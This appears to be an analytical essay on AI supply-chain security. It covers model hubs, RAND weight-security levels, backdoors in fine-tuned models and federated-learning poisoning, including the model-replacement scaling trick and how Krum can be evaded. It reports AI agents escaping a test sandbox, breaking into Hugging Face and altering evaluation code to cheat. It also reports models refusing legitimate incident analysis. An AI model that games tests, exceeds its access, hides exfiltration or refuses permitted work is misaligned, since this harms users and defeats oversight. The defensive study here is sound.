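Researchers can trace some of this shared ancestry on Hugging Face. Longpre and colleagues counted a model as derived from another if its makers started from the other model's weights and then trained them further, compressed them or merged them with other weights. They did not count models that shared only a design or code. By this definition, the Emory radiology model descends from Gemma but not from GPT-4o, even though GPT-4o labelled its training data. Such family trees therefore understate how much models have in common.

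Some model family trees are still large. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* gives the example of IBM's language model Granite 3.1, which had 146 descendants on Hugging Face in 2025. A backdoor in the original could in principle reach all of them. But one large family doesn't prove that the whole hub depends on a few base models, and a family tree records only where weights came from, not whether a flaw survived each developer's changes.

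In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) came closer to measuring how flaws spread. They started with 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security database had flagged as unsafe by January 2026, and searched for them in public code on GitHub, in software packages, among the models from which others were built, and in Spaces, the applications that people run on Hugging Face.

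| Where the flagged models turned up | Flagged models found there | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Public code on GitHub | 3,757 | 5,040 code repositories |
| Projects that publish software packages | 68 | 185 packages |
| Ancestry of other models | 136 | 419 derived models |
| Applications on Hugging Face | 657 | 1,239 applications |

More than three-quarters of the flagged models did not appear in any GitHub project, and fewer than 1% had other models derived from them. But a few spread widely. Four models that Nguyen and colleagues single out had 206 derived models between them, about half of the total. One of the four, a small model that judges the sentiment of a text, appeared in 449 code repositories and 82 applications. Only four of its 24 derived models had moved to the safer Safetensors file format.

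These figures measure exposure to flagged models and don't measure damage. The flags cover files that could run code when opened, unsafe operations and backdoors in a model's design, but not behaviour learned from poisoned data. The flagged model with the most mentions on GitHub was one that Hugging Face made for testing software, so some of the 5,040 repositories never put a flagged model to real use. Only 43 of the 419 derived models were themselves flagged, although many of the others may never have been scanned.

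Even with these limits, the study supports an important part of the monoculture argument. A public warning about a model did not stop other people from building on it. Nguyen and colleagues also looked for recurring patterns in 1,156 code files that used the flagged models, and none of the patterns included a check of where a model came from or whether it was safe. Developers would probably be even less likely to avoid a model with a backdoor in its weights that no scanner had flagged.

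### The break-in at Hugging Face

A hub that distributes models can undo the benefits of having many trainers, because an intruder who controls it could replace any of their models. In July 2026, AI agents broke into one such hub, Hugging Face, though they don't seem to have been trying to replace models.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software weaknesses when the agents got out of their restricted environment and onto the internet. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, dates the attack on Hugging Face to 9–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose agents they were, and OpenAI acknowledged five days later that its models were responsible. Hugging Face believes the agents were trying to cheat on the test by stealing the solutions.

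Hugging Face has found no sign that the agents altered any model it hosts. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published while the investigation was still going on, reported no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or applications, and said that the company had checked its published software and found it clean. The detailed account that followed on 27 July reached the same conclusion. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes that account's finding that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, whose names and files suggested a connection to the test.

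According to Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the agents reached a few of the repositories where Hugging Face keeps its own code and obtained permission to make changes. The company found no unauthorised change that had gone out to users, but Dubach points out that this does not mean the agents could not have made one.

The evidence that the models are intact is fairly good, but it comes mainly from the company that was attacked, with help from outside specialists. Tampering is also less likely because the agents were apparently looking for test answers, and changing someone's model would not have helped them find any. An intruder with the same access who wanted to plant backdoors might have altered the models.

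CNA's *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had taken over Hugging Face user accounts as early as May, before the July attack, according to researchers who reviewed the activity. An attacker who controls an account may need nothing more to replace its owner's models.

If someone had replaced a popular base model, the damage would have depended on when users next downloaded it. A hospital that keeps a fixed copy on its own server would have been safe until its next download, but a system that fetches the latest version each time it starts would have picked up the replacement at its next start. Either way, choosing among ten trainers would have given little protection if all ten distributed their models through Hugging Face.

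The incident is also a practical argument for having more than one supplier. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which refused much of the work because their safety rules could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. It now advises other organisations to choose and test such a model before they need one.

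## The case for relying on a few well-guarded developers

Spreading users among many suppliers limits the damage from any one bad model, but it helps less if the small suppliers are much easier to compromise. In the illustration with 100 users, ten suppliers lost their advantage once each was about five times as risky as the single supplier. The case for a few large developers is that good security could make them safer than small suppliers by at least that factor.

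A large developer can pay for guards, monitoring and specialists that a volunteer or a small company can't afford. It can vet its staff and control who handles the training data. If it hosts the model, it can withdraw or repair a bad version for every user at once. By contrast, people kept building on Hugging Face models long after a public database had flagged them as unsafe. Outside experts could also realistically inspect a handful of companies, but not the publishers of more than two million models.

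Gu and colleagues advised users to choose a trustworthy provider, but didn't explain how to recognise one. RAND, a non-profit research organisation in the United States, gave a partial answer in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which proposes a scale of five security levels.

### Five levels of security

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 specialists, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies, and listed 38 ways of stealing a model's weights. These range from guessing passwords to bribing employees and, at the extreme, a military takeover of the building. Some are cheap, such as using a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a computer. The researchers then defined each security level by the attackers it should be able to stop.

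| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and skilled hackers who attack at random | Access logs, multifactor authentication, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | A programme to detect insider threats, restricted software for using the weights, two independent layers of security |
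| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, occasional integrity tests for staff, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

For a buyer worried about hidden behaviour, the step from SL2 to SL3 is especially important, because SL2 offers no protection against employees, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. At SL3, the developer lets fewer people reach the weights, and those people work through software that makes copying difficult. Some specialists wanted to limit access to a few dozen people, while others thought such a deep cut unnecessary or unworkable. At SL4, the developer also vets its investors. Few small publishers could afford SL3 or SL4.

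Large developers can afford stronger security than they have put in place. No company met SL3 in July 2025, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), although some may have improved since. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's promise to adopt measures based on RAND's, but only "if and when" it sees evidence that its models have reached certain dangerous capabilities. Buyers therefore need to know which security level a supplier has reached, which they can't reliably judge from its size.

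### Theft and tampering

Even a high security level would address only part of the buyer's question. RAND designed the scale to measure protection against theft, copying and imitation of the weights. RAND acknowledges that integrity matters too, but sets it aside and leaves poisoned training data off its list of attacks, so a developer could reach SL4 and still train on poisoned data.

Many of the measures against theft would also make tampering harder. Someone who wants to replace a model with a doctored copy has to get past the same guards, passwords and logs as a thief. Other measures help only against theft. For example, the weights of a leading model take up terabytes, so a developer can hinder a thief by limiting how fast data leaves the building, but this doesn't stop a saboteur, who may need to bring in only a small amount of poisoned text.

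Open-weight models show most clearly how protecting a model's secrecy differs from protecting its integrity. RAND sees no value in securing particular copies of a model once its developer has made it public, which is true if the aim is secrecy. But a public release makes it more important to guard the integrity of the training, because more people will run the resulting model.

Banerjee and Aarne found no equivalent set of levels for integrity, and suggested controls that such a set might include. A developer would regularly check that the hash of the model it is serving matches that of the approved version. Several people would have to approve each release and each dataset change. The developer would keep its data in storage that nobody can overwrite, and would plant known bad examples to check that its filters still catch them.

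These controls would protect fine-tuning better than pre-training. Anyone can put poisoned text on the public internet and hope that a developer collects it for pre-training. Fine-tuning data is mostly private, so an attacker usually needs inside access to poison it, and good security can make that access hard to get. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that developers check this private data less carefully because developers expect attacks to come from outside.

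Training is harder to verify than a finished model. The weights change at every step, so there is no fixed hash to compare them with, and a full record of every step would require an enormous amount of storage. If developers could make training exactly repeatable, an auditor could rerun it and check whether it produced the same weights, but making it repeatable needs more research. Banerjee and Aarne also concede that many of their controls would slow work enough to deter companies from adopting them.

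The more recent *threat model* for a new SL5 standard makes integrity an objective alongside secrecy, and covers inputs that an attacker could use to plant a backdoor. It also treats a misaligned or compromised AI model as a kind of insider. According to the SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI companies, are helping to develop the standard. The first version concentrates on requirements that take years to meet, such as those for buildings and hardware, so that developers could still reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

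In August, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) set out a design for SL5 sites that would run finished models and protect the weights from alteration as well as theft. Special hardware would let data pass in only one direction. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 impossible for the time being, but it now believes that developers could build these sites with proven technology. The sites would have few outside connections and fixed software, so RAND recommends them mainly for national security and emergency services. They would protect a model only after training, so they would also preserve any backdoor it already had.

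RAND has also extended its levels to the techniques and know-how behind AI progress, but that work is again about secrecy. In July, NIST (2026) posted an agenda for a workshop on AI data centres that lists a RAND talk called "Integrity First: Receipts Not Vibes" and another on a RAND standard for SL3. Buyers may eventually be able to ask for an integrity level, but the work so far has concentrated on the top of the scale, which few suppliers could reach soon.

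### What a hub can check

An open hub doesn't control how its publishers train their models, so it has to rely on inspecting the files they upload. Some of those files can attack a computer while it loads them. Python's Pickle format makes this possible because it stores instructions for rebuilding an object, which Python follows as it loads the file. An attacker can write instructions that run a program of their choice.

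*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) compares the formats used by five popular machine learning libraries. Some files contain the whole model, including its design, so a user can load it with one command. Others contain only the weights, which gives an attacker less to work with, but the user has to get the code for the design from somewhere else and trust that source instead.

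Safetensors prevents the Pickle attack because its files contain only data. Formats that try to combine safety with the convenience of a complete model have a worse record. Digregorio and colleagues found six previously unknown flaws in loading methods that their makers promoted as secure, including the "safe mode" in Keras. Each flaw let an attacker use a model file to run any code. The researchers also surveyed people who work with machine learning and found that security labels like these led them to trust the settings.

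Hugging Face scans every upload for known malware and lists suspicious code that a Pickle file would call. It also uses scanners from the security companies Protect AI and JFrog. Kaggle, another large hub, doesn't publicly document any malware scanning of contributed models.

Most scanners look for known patterns, so new attacks can get past them. After a flaw in Keras's format was disclosed in early 2025, Hugging Face added detection rules from Protect AI. Other scanners on the site were still missing the attack weeks later, as Digregorio and colleagues noted in their 2026 paper on monitoring models while they run.

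File scanners can't detect a backdoor that a model has learned, because it adds no instructions to the file. A backdoored model has the same number and arrangement of weights as a clean one of the same design, and only some of the values differ. Finding the backdoor requires testing the model or analysing its weights, which is much harder than scanning a file.

### Rare uploads, cheap backdoors

Known malicious uploads are very rare. Düzgün's scan found five on Hugging Face, or about one in every 650,000 public model repositories. That count doesn't include backdoors learned in training, so it could stay low while those spread.

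Planting a backdoor in a model takes little money or equipment. Haryati and Zychlinski (2026), in *MODEL-AS-A-TROJAN*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, in about three hours on a single Apple M2 Max, a chip found in high-end laptops. When software lets the altered model run commands, the model secretly sends out a password or similar secret from the computer, then answers the user normally. In an ordinary chat it cannot run commands and behaves like any other assistant, so a buyer who tested it that way would see nothing wrong.

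The backdoor worked in all 20 trials in which the researchers instructed the model not to do this. In ten trials they questioned the model directly, and it never disclosed what it had done. The attack also succeeded in an environment that blocked most outside connections, although a stricter list of permitted addresses stopped it. The researchers stored the altered weights in the safetensors format, which made them safe to load but did not change what the model had learned.

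Haryati and Zychlinski also describe work by the security company ProjectDiscovery, which backdoored a model with 7 billion parameters for less than $50. ProjectDiscovery reported that the backdoor worked every time its trigger phrase appeared and never on prompts without it. A third 2026 demonstration, SilentCall, used a date as the trigger. Once the chosen year arrived, the model stole credentials on at least 99.6% of triggered requests. Standard tests of the model's behaviour had not detected the backdoor.

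These are laboratory results, and Haryati and Zychlinski work for JFrog, which sells security tools. A real attacker would also have to persuade people to download the model, though that may not be very difficult, since Hugging Face users often download models from unaffiliated individuals. The demonstrations support the case for guarded developers because an attacker who publishes a model doesn't have to break into anything. To alter a model at a company with SL3 security, an attacker would have to defeat the company's defences, recruit an employee or get poisoned data past its filters.

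*Malicious AI Models Undermine Software Supply-Chain Security* advises organisations to use trusted providers and repositories, and to keep monitoring a model once it is in use. The advice on monitoring applies to large developers' models too.

### Insiders and intruders

A well-guarded developer can still be dishonest, or employ someone who is. RAND's specialists generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk. Banerjee and Aarne think executives deserve particular scrutiny, because they can often override security controls, explain unusual access as a business need and influence the reviews meant to catch them. They cite Volkswagen's emissions fraud as one precedent. That fraud closely resembles a backdoor, because software in the cars recognised an official test and reduced pollution while the test lasted.

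Tighter security can make a dishonest insider harder to catch. Banerjee and Aarne suggest dividing knowledge of the data filters among separate teams, so that no single employee can work out how to get poisoned data past all of them. They acknowledge that this concentrates power among the few people who understand the whole system. Dividing the knowledge may also leave fewer colleagues able to notice if one of those people changes the system.

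An owner's views can also influence a model without anyone planning it. In July 2025, Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, turned out to be consulting Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* reports that xAI said it had not intended this. Outsiders could discover the behaviour because it affected answers to ordinary questions. They would have been much less likely to notice behaviour that depended on a secret trigger.

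Events in 2026 also showed that leading developers can't keep everyone out of their systems or control their own AI agents inside them. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026), five of its agents ran commands on the company's research computers on 19 July, changing evaluation settings and retrieving private grading code. Customers and governments rely on evaluations to judge whether a model is safe, so altering them is an integrity problem even though the settings and code aren't part of a model's weights.

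Haryati and Zychlinski describe what appears to be a separate incident, in which an OpenAI agent in training found a gap in its restricted environment and used it to consult an outside chatbot. Nobody had trained the agent to do anything malicious. OpenAI paused tool use by its most capable models, including in training and evaluation, until it could fix the problem.

In October, Cathedral, an outside security startup, said that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems in under 12 hours (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*). The agents got in through third-party software, according to *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026).

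Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached meeting notes, details of pay and job offers, and staff messages, but said it had not reached customers' conversations with Anthropic's model Claude, the company's source code or any model weights. AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026) adds that, according to Anthropic, the company's monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company closed off the access the same day. Anthropic also accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders who report flaws. According to Abdullahi, Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

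If Anthropic's account is accurate, the barriers between its office systems and its models held. But office systems are a useful place to begin a more serious attack. The spies in Banerjee and Aarne's scenario started by stealing engineers' passwords, and staff messages could help an attacker decide whom to target. RAND also anticipated the route through third-party software, since SL3 requires a company's suppliers to be about as secure as the company itself.

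The two companies' disclosures count against the idea that a large budget is enough to keep a developer's systems under control, though they don't show that anyone planted a backdoor. They are weaker evidence that small publishers would be safer, because a publisher without monitoring might never discover a break-in.

### Hosted or downloaded

A user who chooses a well-guarded developer can still run their own copy of its model. Radiologists at Emory, for example, adapted their own copy of a model from Google DeepMind, one of the largest developers. A hospital controls its own copy, but if somebody discovers a backdoor, the hospital has to hear about it and then replace the model on its own.

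The developer of a hosted model can repair it for everyone and watch for suspicious behaviour across all its users, but the users can examine only its answers. *a research agenda for secret loyalties* describes an experiment in which Lamerton and Roger (2026) fine-tuned models to favour a particular party under narrow conditions. Auditors with realistic access, but without the weights, couldn't tell these models from normal ones. Asking the models directly never revealed the loyalty, even when the auditors knew roughly what kind to look for.

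A developer can answer this objection by letting outside inspectors examine the weights without publishing them. The user must then trust the inspectors and trust that the model on the server is the one they examined. Regular hash checks would help confirm that the two models match, especially if the checks ran on hardware outside the developer's control.

A fixed copy from a well-guarded trainer seems the better choice for a system that reads scans inside a closed hospital network, where an attacker would struggle to deliver a trigger, but quick repairs and central monitoring matter more for a coding agent that reads web pages all day. As a further precaution, Banerjee and Aarne suggest that the US government could buy models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and have employees use each company's models to check the work of the others.

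## The case for spreading training among many parties

One party decides what the model learns, whether a user picks from ten suppliers or relies on a single well-guarded developer. Good security keeps intruders out of a training run, but it protects much less against a dishonest trainer. The strongest case for spreading training is that if planting a backdoor required several independent parties to collude, users wouldn't need to work out which of them were honest.

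Suppose ten organisations train one model jointly, and each has a 2% chance of sabotaging it in a given year, through a dishonest employee or an intruder. If planting a backdoor takes four saboteurs working together, the chance of a backdoor that year is at most about 1 in 33,000. If any one participant can plant it alone, the chance rises to 18.3%. That is the same as the chance that at least one of ten separate suppliers is sabotaged, but a backdoor in the joint model reaches everyone who uses it. Depending on how much influence a single participant has, joint training is therefore either far safer than relying on one trainer with the same 2% risk or about nine times as risky.

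An organisation can train its own model to avoid relying on outside trainers, or use one that volunteers have trained over the internet. Each option removes the need to trust some people but requires trusting others.

### Training in-house

An organisation that trains its own model no longer has to trust an outside trainer, model hub or host. It depends instead on its own staff and security, which may be weaker than a large developer's, and it usually still uses other people's code and data.

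This can be a good exchange for a narrow task, such as sorting one type of scan, if the hospital has enough examples. Training a general language model is much harder. Emory's team could adapt Gemma for about six dollars because Google had already paid for the pre-training. To stop relying on Google, the hospital would have to repeat that stage itself.

Organisations other than the biggest companies can now train large models if somebody lends them the computers. *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) describes work on a model with about a trillion parameters on shared public machines. *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (Open Athena, 2026) announces another large run, by an open research project that began at Stanford and received the computing time as a gift from a foundation. *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程*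 (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, reports that the run needs 11 of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 systems for about three months. Each system holds 72 processors, for a total of 792. Few hospitals could obtain that many, and one that borrowed them would have to trust whoever ran them.

Marin's team also publishes its code, data recipe and training curves during the run. Users of the finished model still depend on one trainer, but outsiders can examine that trainer's choices and may notice a suspicious dataset. These records alone do not prove that the released weights came from the recorded run.

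### How federated averaging works

A hospital that has too few patients to train a good model alone may also be unable to pool its records with other hospitals, for privacy reasons. Google researchers faced a similar problem with phones. Everything people type would be useful for training a keyboard's word predictor, but it includes private messages and passwords. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced federated learning so that the data could stay on the phones. Their method for combining the phones' changes to the model is called federated averaging:

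1. A central server creates a model with starting weights $w_0$.
2. In each round $t$, the server picks a random group of participants, $S_t$, and sends them the current weights, $w_t$.
3. Each participant trains its copy on its own data, usually going through the data several times. For each small batch of examples $b$, it changes the weights by $w \leftarrow w - s\nabla\ell(w;b)$. Here $\ell$ measures the model's error, $\nabla\ell$ is the gradient, which points in the direction that increases the error fastest, and $s$ sets the size of the step.
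4. Participant $k$ sends its new weights, $w_{t+1}^k$, back to the server and keeps the data.
5. The server averages the results, counting participants with more data more heavily, and starts the next round:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{d_k}{d}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

Here $d_k$ is the number of examples that participant $k$ holds, and $d$ is the total across all participants in the round. Suppose one hospital has 300 scans and another has 100, and training moves one weight to 0.8 at the first and 0.4 at the second. The new shared weight is $0.75 \times 0.8 + 0.25 \times 0.4 = 0.7$.

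When McMahan and colleagues averaged two digit classifiers that had started from different random weights, the resulting network performed badly. When both started from the same weights and then trained on different digits, the averaged network did better than either one. This is why the server sends everyone the same model at the start of each round. Because participants do a lot of training between rounds, the method needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds of communication than one that combined results after every step.

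Federated learning removes the need to trust a central collector with raw data, but participants still need to trust the server, as McMahan and colleagues acknowledge. It also lets every participant influence the model, so a hospital in a federation of ten relies on the staff and security of the other nine.

### Model replacement

Averaging does not reliably limit the damage one participant can do, because participants can exaggerate their updates. A participant who supplies one of a hundred updates can therefore have much more than a hundredth of the influence. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) showed that one participant can use this to replace the whole shared model with a backdoored one.

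They write $G^t$ for the shared model at round $t$ and $L_i^{t+1}$ for the model that participant $i$ sends back. Out of $n$ participants, $m$ take part in a given round, and the server computes

$$G^{t+1} = G^t + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(L_i^{t+1} - G^t\right)$$

where $\eta$ controls how far each round moves the shared model. The attacker has privately trained a backdoored model, $X$, and wants the server to end up with it. Late in training, the honest participants' changes are small and point in different directions, so they roughly cancel out. The attacker can then ignore them and submit

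$$\tilde{L} = \frac{n}{\eta}\left(X - G^t\right) + G^t$$

The factor $n/\eta$, which was 100 in the experiments, cancels the server's division. Suppose one weight in the shared model is 0.50 and the attacker wants 0.53. Submitting 0.53 would move the shared weight only to 0.5003, so the attacker multiplies the difference of 0.03 by 100 and submits 3.50. The server divides the change of 3.00 by 100 and adds the resulting 0.03 to the old weight, which gives 0.53. Doing this for every weight replaces the entire model.

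In the first test, 100 participants jointly trained an image classifier, with ten taking part in each round. The attacker wanted the classifier to label cars with a particular feature, such as green paint or racing stripes, as birds. Green cars already exist, so the attacker doesn't have to add a trigger to any picture. One attacker in one round immediately raised the backdoor's success rate to almost 100% without reducing accuracy on the main task. The success rate then fell gradually as honest participants continued training.

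The other test used a word predictor trained on posts by about 80,000 Reddit users. The attacker tried to make the model complete a certain sentence with a chosen word, such as "delicious" after "pasta from Astoria is". Controlling eight users gave the attacker a 50% success rate, averaged over 100 rounds. Attackers who could only poison their own data, without scaling up their updates, needed at least 50 times as many users. The paper's introduction gives 400, while its results section gives 2.5% of participants, which would be about 2,000.

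Backdoors planted early in training soon faded, while those planted near the end tended to last. The models were small, with at most 10 million parameters, and the attack is easy to notice if anyone inspects the updates. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) calls model replacement highly effective but less realistic than making smaller changes over many rounds. If only one participant makes those smaller changes, the others' honest training may erase them.

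### Krum and the trouble with outliers

A server that can see the updates could discard any that differ greatly from the rest. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) designed such a rule, called Krum, in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*. They proved that no weighted average can withstand even one participant who is free to send anything, so Krum selects a single update instead.

Let $V_1, \ldots, V_n$ be the updates, of which up to $f$ may be bad. Krum gives each update a score by adding up its squared distances to the $n - f - 2$ updates nearest to it:

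$$s(i) = \sum_{j\,\text{near}\,i} \lVert V_i - V_j \rVert^2$$

Under Krum, the server uses the update with the lowest score. Suppose six participants, one of them bad, submit updates of 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.5 and 100 for a model with one weight. The average is 17.6. Krum scores each number by adding up its squared distances to its three nearest neighbours, and picks 1.0, which scores 0.09. The score for 100 is over 29,000.

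Counting only near neighbours prevents a trick that two attackers could otherwise use. One sends an extreme update to move the centre of the group far away, and the other submits an update at the new centre, which then has the smallest total distance to all the other updates.

Krum's guarantee requires $2f + 2 < n$, where $f$ is the number of bad participants and $n$ is the total, so it can tolerate at most a little under half being bad. With ten participants, it can tolerate three bad ones. The guarantee also assumes that honest participants draw their data from the same source and that their updates don't vary much. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) restates the limit on this variation. With 100 participants, ten of them bad, the formula requires the typical error in an honest update to be less than about a twentieth of the length of the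 true gradient. This condition gets harder to meet as a model approaches its final form, because the gradient shrinks, and that is also when model replacement works best.

Even when the condition holds, Krum guarantees only that training will make progress on the main task, which an attacker planting a backdoor also wants. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that Krum made their attack easier. Late in training, honest updates scatter in all directions around the current model, so an attacker can submit a backdoored model very close to the current one, near the centre of the honest updates. Krum is then likely to choose it, and since the server no longer averages updates, the attacker doesn't need to scale up its own. In a test with 1,000 participants in one round, an attacker who controlled a tiny fraction of them had a high chance of having its model selected.

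Krum can also fail at its original purpose. *Fall of Empires* (2019) proves that, under certain conditions, attackers who know the honest updates can submit a small step in the opposite direction that is close enough to those updates for Krum to select it. Applying that step makes the model worse.

Discarding outliers also hurts honest participants with unusual data. If a children's hospital joined a federation of general hospitals, its updates would differ from the others', and Krum would probably ignore them, even though the federation may have invited the hospital to learn from its patients. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) reports a test in which 1,000 participants with uneven data trained an image classifier with no attackers present. Accuracy was 86.6% with plain averaging and 46.9% with Krum.

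Multi-Krum, which selects several updates and averages them, avoids most of that loss, scoring 86.2% in the same comparison. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) gives the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust, meaning that its result stays close to the honest average. But a backdoored model can also be close to that average, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues consider Multi-Krum vulnerable to a version of their attack.

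### Privacy against inspection

All these rules require someone to look at individual updates, which can reveal the data behind them. In a simple language model, an update can show exactly which words a person typed. Later versions of federated learning therefore use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that lets the server compute the sum of the updates without revealing any individual update. In a simple version, each pair of phones shares a secret random number, which one phone adds to its update and the other subtracts. The server receives only scrambled updates, but the random numbers cancel when it adds them together.

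With secure aggregation, the server can't notice that one update is 100 times too large or find out who sent it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues conclude that this makes their attack easier. Krum also conflicts with privacy, because it publishes one participant's model as the new shared model, and others can partly reconstruct that participant's data from it.

*ByzSecAgg* (2023) describes a cryptographic scheme designed to keep updates secret while resisting bad ones. If it works, the server can apply outlier rules while keeping updates private, but a backdoored update can still pass if it resembles those from honest participants. A small federation could instead appoint an auditor to inspect the updates, but it would have to trust the auditor with whatever they reveal.

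### How many attackers are realistic

Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, argue that researchers have greatly exaggerated the danger from malicious participants. Studies of attacks often assume that the attacker controls up to 25% of participants. For Google's keyboard, which has about a billion installations, that would be 250 million phones. An attacker would have to buy and modify phones at about $25 each, or take over other people's and keep control of them undetected. They suggest a realistic limit of 0.1% of participants for an attacker who only poisons data, and 0.01% for one who breaks into the devices and alters updates directly.

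They then measured the damage at those limits when the server used plain averaging:

| Dataset | No attack | Poisoned data, 0.1% of participants | Altered updates, 0.01% of participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters (FEMNIST) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Shopping records (Purchase) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

A ten-point fall is significant, but simple defences removed most of the harm. Even when the attacker controlled 1% of participants, robust methods of combining updates usually kept the loss below one point. Norm-bounding, one of the methods that needs the least computation, shrinks any update that exceeds a fixed size. It did not reduce accuracy in the comparison where Krum performed so badly.

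These experiments tested attacks meant to make the model worse in general, not backdoors. The eight attackers among 80,000 Reddit users were 0.01% of participants, the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic, and their backdoor worked against plain averaging. Limiting the size of updates should help here too, since model replacement depends on sending exaggerated updates. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues combined a size limit with random noise, the attacker needed at least 5% of the participants in a round, or 50 out of 1,000. Someone who controls 0.01% of all phones would average one phone in every ten rounds of that size. Limits tight enough to stop the attack completely also made the model much less accurate.

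This is reassuring for a keyboard with a billion users, as long as the server can enforce the limit without seeing the updates, but less so for ten hospitals, where one bad hospital is 10% of the participants in every round. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that attacks through altered updates are unlikely in such a group because contracts bind its members and professionals maintain their software. That is reasonable, but it still requires each hospital to trust the others, and the reason for spreading the training was to avoid having to trust any one party.

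### Training over the internet

Some projects let strangers help train a language model from scratch. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes this from a large company spreading one run across several of its own data centres. In the company's case, the computers are in different places but a single trainer is still in charge.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest community run as of March 2026 and compares it with two earlier ones, INTELLECT-1 and Psyche Consilience. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller but more radical run, Pluralis-8B. The table adds Marin for scale. Its computation figures for the four internet runs are estimates based on the common rule of six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text.

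| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Computation (operations) | Who could join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Approved participants |
| Psyche Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Approved participants |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Anyone with suitable hardware |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10²² | Anyone who passes a software check |
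| Marin (one project) | 535 billion, 23 billion active per token | About 18 trillion planned | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | Not an internet run |

Covenant-72B used less than a fifth of the computation planned for Marin, which is itself an academic project on donated machines. On a standard test of general knowledge it scored 67.1%, against 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, so it roughly matched a good open-weight model from 2023. A buyer who needs the most capable model can't currently get one from decentralised training. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* estimates that such training is growing about twentyfold a year and could technically work at the scale of the leading models, but that these projects are unlikely to gather enough computing power this decade.

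At least 70 participants contributed to Covenant-72B. Anyone could join without approval, but each needed at least eight Nvidia B200 processors, which excludes most hobbyists. A program called the validator checks each participant's update by applying it to the model and measuring whether the model gets better at predicting a small sample of text. It also compares the improvement on the text it assigned to that participant with the improvement on other text, which helps catch people who copy someone else's work. The validator chooses at most 20 contributors a round, and the system rescales their updates according to the median size so that no single one dominates.

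The rescaling should stop the crude form of model replacement. But the prediction test has the same weakness as the acceptance test that Gu and colleagues defeated, because an update that improves the model on ordinary text and also adds a backdoor will pass. The test works well against participants who are lazy or submit junk, which is a problem when people earn rewards for taking part.

Users of Covenant-72B also have to trust the organisers, who ran the validator, prepared the training text and fine-tuned the chat version themselves after the joint run ended. Someone would probably find it easier to plant a backdoor during that fine-tuning than as one of 20 contributors to a round.

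Pluralis-8B was trained with its layers split into seven stages. Each contributor held only one stage and passed its results to the next over the internet. Over 40 days, 330 machines took part, most of them with consumer graphics cards, and participants joined 669 times and left 607 times. Avraham and colleagues report that no single party ever held the full weights. This makes it harder for a participant to steal the model or replace all of it at once. But the run still depended on the company's gatekeeping, even though no company owned the computers. A single component called the Authorizer decided which machines could join and verified the software they ran, and the company hosted the services that monitored the run and saved its progress.

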